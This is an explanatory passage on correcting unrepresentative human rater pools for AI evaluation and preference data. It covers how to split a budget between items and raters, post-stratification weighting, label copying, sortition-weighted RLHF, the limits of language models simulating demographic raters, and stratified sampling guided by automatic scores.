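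The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to show that their data reflect the device's intended patients by traits such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, and to report how well the device works for different groups. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and the agency may change the draft before finalising it.

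The draft says manufacturers should describe how they established the reference label, what expertise and instructions the labellers had, and how they resolved disagreements. It asks about the labellers' competence but not their age or ethnicity, which makes sense when a label has a factually correct answer. But qualifications are only a rough guide to label quality. The dermatologists who judged the Stanford photographs were qualified, yet they missed cancers on dark skin. A manufacturer could have discovered how many only by comparing their labels with biopsies separately for each skin tone.

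## Can more raters, weighting or simulated raters correct an unrepresentative pool?

A company whose rater pool fails an audit can hire more raters, give some raters' labels more weight, or use a language model to simulate the kinds of people the pool lacks. Each remedy corrects a different kind of error, so a company can spend heavily on one and still have the problem the audit found.

### Many items or many raters?

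A team that can afford 1,000 labels could have 1,000 conversations rated once each, or 50 conversations rated by 20 people each. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to compare how well such splits reveal that one AI model is better than another.

The simulator starts from a real dataset and estimates how opinion tends to divide on its items. It then invents new items, each with its own probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a rater says "unsafe". It draws a number of human labels for the item from these probabilities, and the same number of outputs for model A, which therefore imitates the raters perfectly. Model B's outputs come from a mixture:

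$$p_B = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon \times \text{random noise}.$$

Model A is better by construction, so a good test should detect its advantage. The researchers repeated each simulation 1,000 times and checked whether chance could explain A's lead. They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

They did this for five datasets and several ways of scoring the models. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common output matches the raters' most common label. Total variation compares the full distribution of labels, such as 70% "unsafe" from the raters against 60% from the model. The table gives the smallest budget that reliably separated the models when $\varepsilon$ was 0.3, and in brackets the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

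| Dataset | Labels needed for majority-vote accuracy | Labels needed for the spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1 rater per item) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES, smaller set | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3CODE | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

When the metric is accuracy, money is usually better spent on more items than on more raters per item, because a majority vote discards most of the information that extra raters add. Suppose 70% of people would call a conversation unsafe, and model A labels it unsafe in 70% of its outputs and model B in 60%. With 101 outputs from each model, the majority label is almost certain to be "unsafe" for both. Both then match the raters' majority and get the same accuracy score. The shares of "unsafe" labels still differ by ten points,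 and more raters make the measurement of that difference more precise.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. They also conclude that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item suits the score being used.

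### How far to trust the numbers

The conclusion about three to five raters seems sound, but the larger numbers in the table are only the best settings at a given budget, and fewer raters may have been nearly as good. In one set of simulations with 2,500 labels, using more raters per item didn't help. The spread-of-opinion score favoured the better model 86% of the time with one rater per item and 82% with 100, while accuracy favoured it 86% and 41% of the time.

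With 80 raters per item, 500 labels also cover only six conversations. Six are enough in the simulation because model B is a little worse on every kind of item. A real chatbot might be fine on most subjects but dangerous on drug doses, and six conversations could easily include no question about drugs.

The budget of 1,000 also depends on how much the models differ. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, almost a third of model B's behaviour is noise. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, describe a companion study of seven datasets that simulated small shifts in a model's average ratings. Even with 1,000 items, detecting these shifts took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 labels. That study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that as many as 100 ratings per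 item could make results more repeatable at a fixed budget.

The original simulator treats every label as independent, as though a new person rated each item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. For the toxic comments, which the same raters had labelled in batches of 20, the total number of labels needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For DICES, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one score that compares the spread of opinion. This is the strict-rater problem again, since one unusual person affects every item they label.

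The follow-up also weakens the rule that accuracy favours many items. On the DICES conversations, accuracy worked best with 40 raters per item instead of one, and needed 5,000 labels. An older paper, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), reports that rating each document once ranks systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. It compared only one rating per document with two, so it doesn't conflict with a finding about ten or more.

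### More raters from the same pool

Dividing the budget differently does not change who the raters are. In the auditor's three-group example, the raters in the pool called 26% of answers unsafe, while the population would have called 31% unsafe, because the pool had too few people from group C, the strictest group.

With 200 raters, the wrong mix causes an error of five points and chance causes a typical error of about 1.4, which combine to about 5.2 (the square root of the sum of their squares). Using ten times as many raters in the same proportions only reduces the total to 5.0. A pool with the right proportions would reach a typical error of five points with only 16 raters, so a few dozen would typically come closer to the truth than 2,000 in the wrong proportions.

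### Giving some raters more weight

Post-stratification corrects the pool's group proportions without hiring more raters. Each rater gets a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the pool.

| Group | Share of the pool | Share of adults | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| B | 30% | 35% | 1.17 |
| C | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |

The weighted average of the pool's labels is 31%, which matches the population. But the result now depends more on a few people. If one of ten raters from group C flagged 90% of answers and a replacement flagged 10%, the overall rate would fall by two points with weights and by 0.8 without them. A standard formula expresses this cost as the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision. For 100 raters it is

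$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{60(0.67)^2 + 30(1.17)^2 + 10(2.5)^2} \approx 77.$$

Weighting is worthwhile in this example because it removes the five-point error caused by the wrong mix of raters, while the typical error from chance rises from 2.0 points to 2.3. If the groups' views had been similar enough for the wrong mix to cause an error of less than about one point, weighting would have made the estimate slightly worse.

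The loss of precision from weighting grows quickly when a group is very scarce. If the pool were 60% A, 38% B and 2% C, 100 weighted raters would give only about as much precision as 27 unweighted raters, because the two raters from C would account for a quarter of the result.

Targeted recruitment works well alongside weighting. The company's 200 raters give an effective sample size of about 154 after weighting. Hiring 40 more in the same proportions raises that to about 185, but hiring all 40 from group C raises it to about 226. For preference data, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) similarly recommends defining the target population, recruiting by quota through several channels, and using weights to correct any remaining imbalance.

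Weights also need to target the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) analyses a survey of AI users and explains that weighting them to match all adults would have added bias. AI users are younger and better educated than adults overall, so those weights would have made the sample look more like people who don't use AI. The paper instead estimates the make-up of the AI-using population and weights the sample to match it.

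### Copying labels for training

A weighted average is enough to report a percentage, but a company may also want to train a model on the corrected data. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a simple method that copies labels from underrepresented raters.

In their test case, each tweet has labels from six type A raters and three type B raters, while the population is half A and half B. Each type's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the raters, which gives 0.5 ÷ 0.67 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 ÷ 0.33 = 1.5 for B. Labels can only be copied a whole number of times, so the method multiplies all the weights by a constant, here 4/3, which gives 1 and 2. It then rounds each weight to a whole number and includes that many copies of each label in the dataset. Each A label appears once and each B label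 twice, so the tweet has six of each.

The constant matters because rounding can undo the correction. In the three-group example, multiplying the weights by 1.5 and rounding gives 1, 2 and 4, so the labels become 37.5% A, 37.5% B and 25% C. Multiplying by 6 gives 4, 7 and 15, which matches the population exactly but makes the training set six times as large. Training software that accepts weights directly avoids the rounding.

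Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 real tweets with two types of simulated rater, A and B. They took the share of real raters who called each tweet offensive, then lowered it for type A and raised it for type B by 5 to 30 percentage points. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on balanced data, on two sets with too many A labels, and on a set corrected by copying. They did the same for hate speech.

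For offensive language, training on the skewed sets worsened the model's calibration, and the effect grew with the difference between the types. Copying reversed almost all of this effect. The F1 score, which depends only on the model's yes-or-no classifications, hardly differed between the four training sets.

Suppose that 40% of type A people and 80% of type B people find a tweet offensive. In a population split evenly between the two types, 60% find it offensive. In a pool that is two-thirds A, 53% do. The majority label is "offensive" in both cases, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the skewed pool. The error in the percentage matters when a filter uses a different cut-off, such as blocking anything above 55%.

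The results for hate speech were unclear. Only about 17% of the labels were positive, and over part of the range the model trained on balanced data was worse calibrated than the others. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of the simulation. The design may matter a great deal, because if no real rater called a tweet hateful, type A's rate can't go below zero but type B's can rise to 20%, which makes the simulated population's rate 10%. The test apparently still used the original 0% as the right answer, so a model that learned the simulated population correctly would score worse. When the researchers looked only at tweets on which opinion was nearly evenly split, where this can't happen, copying seemed to help for hate speech too.

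The experiment shows that the arithmetic works in training, but the test was easy because it met three conditions that are not guaranteed in real pools: the raters differed only in type, the researchers knew everyone's type, and the type B raters in the pool were a random sample of type B people.

### Weighting real preferences

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried weighting real raters in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used the preferences of 1,394 PRISM participants and aimed to match US adults on seven traits, including religion and education. Their method imitates how organisers choose a citizens' assembly, by drawing lots subject to quotas. They trained one set of models on the choices of a single panel of 145 people drawn this way, and another on everyone's choices, weighting each person by their chance of being drawn.

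The models were small versions of Llama, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers compared them using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers.

Weighting helped the largest model only a little. The weighted version beat the unweighted one in 52% of comparisons (interval 50.6% to 53.4%), while the version trained on the panel beat the unweighted one in 62%.

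Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels that could have been drawn. A real panel and a weighted pool therefore represent the same population on average, so the panel's greater success probably has a cause other than better representativeness. Repeated training on the same data might explain it, because the panel supplied only 5,737 comparisons against 57,750 for the full pool. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model saw each comparison about 20 times and the others saw each about twice. But when the researchers retrained the panel's model for fewer steps, the order of the models stayed the same, with slightly smaller gaps. The remaining explanation is chance, since they drew only one panel, and they could test this by drawing more.

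Even the two-point gain from weighting may not be due to the demographic weights. The weighted version also gave every participant the same total influence before applying those weights, whereas the unweighted version gave more influence to people who had rated more answers. The quotas were based on US adults, but only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the American part of the PRISM study.

### What weights can't repair

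Weighting cannot increase the share of a group that has no raters in the pool. The usual workaround is to merge the missing group with a similar one. If the pool had no raters from group C and the company counted C as part of B, it would estimate an unsafe rate of 0.40 × 20 + 0.60 × 30 = 26%. This is the same wrong estimate that the original pool gave, but it would now be described as "weighted to the census".

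Weighting also assumes that the raters from each group resemble the rest of the group. Suppose members of group C would flag 20% of answers on average, but only the strictest volunteered, and they flag 50%. The true population rate is 23.5%. The unweighted pool gives 26% and the weighted pool 31%, so weighting triples the error by giving these atypical raters more influence. Eckman and colleagues add that raters must report their own traits accurately, which they don't always do.

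Weighting is weakest for verdicts on single items. If five random raters from the example pool label each answer, 59% of answers will have no rater from group C. If an answer has three raters from A, one from B and one from C, the rater from C holds 44% of the weighted vote. Weights can correct an average over hundreds of answers, but a company that wants group C's view of a particular answer has to ask more members of group C.

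### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Language models could in principle simulate the missing raters at almost no cost. Rastogi and colleagues tested this on the DIVE images with a small Gemma model from Google, with 4 billion parameters. They gave it the same instructions as the human raters, and in some versions also told it to represent a particular group, such as East Asian women from Generation X. They measured the rank correlation between its harm scores and that group's, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

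The correlation averaged 0.024 without demographic information and 0.23 with it. Adding examples of human ratings to the prompt made no further difference. A correlation of 0.23 means the model put about 62% of pairs in the same order as the human raters, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

The improvement looks large mainly because the original correlation was so low. Even a rough judge of harm should score higher than 0.024 on images that include severed limbs, so the original prompt seems to have failed for every group. With the longer prompt, the correlation rose by similar amounts, between 0.19 and 0.23, for every gender, age band and ethnic group. This could mean that the longer prompt made the model do the task properly, rather than that the model knew how the groups differ. Deliberately naming the wrong group in the prompt would help to test this. If the correlation stayed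 near 0.23, the demographic details would be having little effect. Rastogi and colleagues describe the model's ability to simulate people as low overall.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 openly available models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on texts that people had rated for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the five points of the scale with the spread of a group's ratings, and scored the similarity from 0 to 1.

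When no group was named, the models matched White and college-educated raters best, and women and men about equally. The gap between White and Black raters averaged 0.047 for models tuned to follow instructions, the kind companies use as judges. Part of any such gap comes from the data, because the average text had only six ratings and small groups often contributed just one or two of them. The gap shrank when the researchers allowed for this, but the tuned models still matched White raters best.

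On average, naming a group in the prompt did not change how closely the tuned models matched that group's raters, because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. When the task was rating offensiveness, telling a model to answer as a Black rater lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, and the loss for Black women was 0.087. A company that used such prompts to fill a gap in its pool would have got ratings less like those of the people it wanted to include.

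The direction of the errors suggests that the models rely on stereotypes. Women's offensiveness ratings were 0.003 higher than the average rater's on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling the tuned models that the rater was a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found emails less polite than the average rater did, but the models rated emails as more polite when told that the rater was Asian.

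Occhipinti and colleagues also report that Black raters scored offensiveness 0.052 above average, while the models' scores rose by 0.080 when the rater was described as Black. They present this as the models exaggerating the difference by about half. This comparison is weaker because the ratings come from POPQUORN, where Maurer and colleagues found that the difference for Black raters had a standard error of 0.16 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 0.04 on the scale used here. The true human difference could be zero or larger than the models'.

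Larger models generally matched people better, but they gained no more than small ones from being told whom to represent. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of the 23 and may do better, but the comparison by size gives little reason to assume so. Orlikowski and colleagues similarly found that demographic traits did not help their trained model predict the ratings of people it had not seen.

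### Predicting a group's average

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the best case for simulated raters. They asked models to predict what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For each of 120 comments, they compared the models' predictions with the judgements of at least 50 members of the relevant group. They also asked other people to make these predictions.

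The tested GPT models predicted a group's labels better than individual people did, including members of that group. For women, one model prediction was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

The reason is mostly statistical. The expected squared error of any estimate is

$$\text{error}^2 = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

One woman's label is an unbiased estimate of women's average view, but it has high variance because she can only answer yes or no. A model's estimate is somewhat biased but barely changes from one run to the next. The model is more accurate than the average of a few women's labels and less accurate than the average of many, because averaging reduces variance but not bias.

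However, three to five labels are a low standard. If half of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's yes-or-no labels is typically off by 25 percentage points. With 50 women, the error falls to seven points, but asking the model 50 times would barely improve its answer.

A model could also predict women's average view well while ignoring the word "women", because women and men mostly agree on which comments are more toxic. But correcting a skewed pool depends on how groups differ. When Amin and colleagues tested predictions of how men and non-binary people differed on each comment, human predictors beat most of the models.

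The models' errors in DICES were also larger for narrower and less common groups. Some of this increase probably comes from unreliable measured averages, because the narrowest groups contain only a handful of raters. Small group size can't easily explain why predictions were worse for Black raters than for White raters, since the dataset has similar numbers of each. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably improve predictions and sometimes made them worse. The models' written reasoning suggests that they shifted from estimating what a group would say to applying a definition of toxicity.

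Even a small number of real raters can be better than a simulation when they are a fair sample of their group. In the three-group example, group C makes up a quarter of the population. If a model's estimate of C's unsafe rate were wrong by 15 points, the overall figure would be wrong by almost four points. The 20 real raters from group C have a typical error of about 4.5 points, which adds only about 1.1 points of error to the overall figure.

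### Where AI judges are more useful

AI judges are better at applying written rules than at representing people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether chatbot answers broke rules in a detailed rubric. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time. The comparison used only 90 examples, so the true gap could be several percentage points. The result supports using a model to apply written rules, but it doesn't show whether the public would accept those rules.

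Developers also mix a small set of human labels with a much larger set from a model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) points out that this arrangement introduces bias wherever the model's preferences differ from people's. Collecting more of the model's labels doesn't reduce that bias.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a safer division of labour, in which a model helps to decide which items people label but contributes nothing to the verdicts. The team sorts all its items into bands by their automatic scores, has people label a random sample from each band, and combines the results:

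$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_h \left(\text{band } h\text{'s share of all items}\right) \times \left(\text{human rate in band } h\right).$$

Suppose a model sorts a chatbot's conversations into two bands. The high-risk band holds 10% of conversations, and people would call 40% of those unsafe. The low-risk band holds the rest, and people would call 2% of those unsafe, so the overall rate is 5.8%. Labelling 500 random conversations estimates that rate with a typical error of about 1.0 percentage points. Drawing about 140 of the 500 from the high-risk band reduces the error to about 0.8 points, which would take nearly 900 labels with random sampling. If the model's scores were useless, the estimate would still be right on average, but less precise.

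This reduces the number of human labels a company needs, so it can afford raters who are harder to recruit. The estimate still reflects the views of the people who gave the labels. In the three-group example, it would be more precise but still 26% until the company weighted the pool or hired more people from group C.
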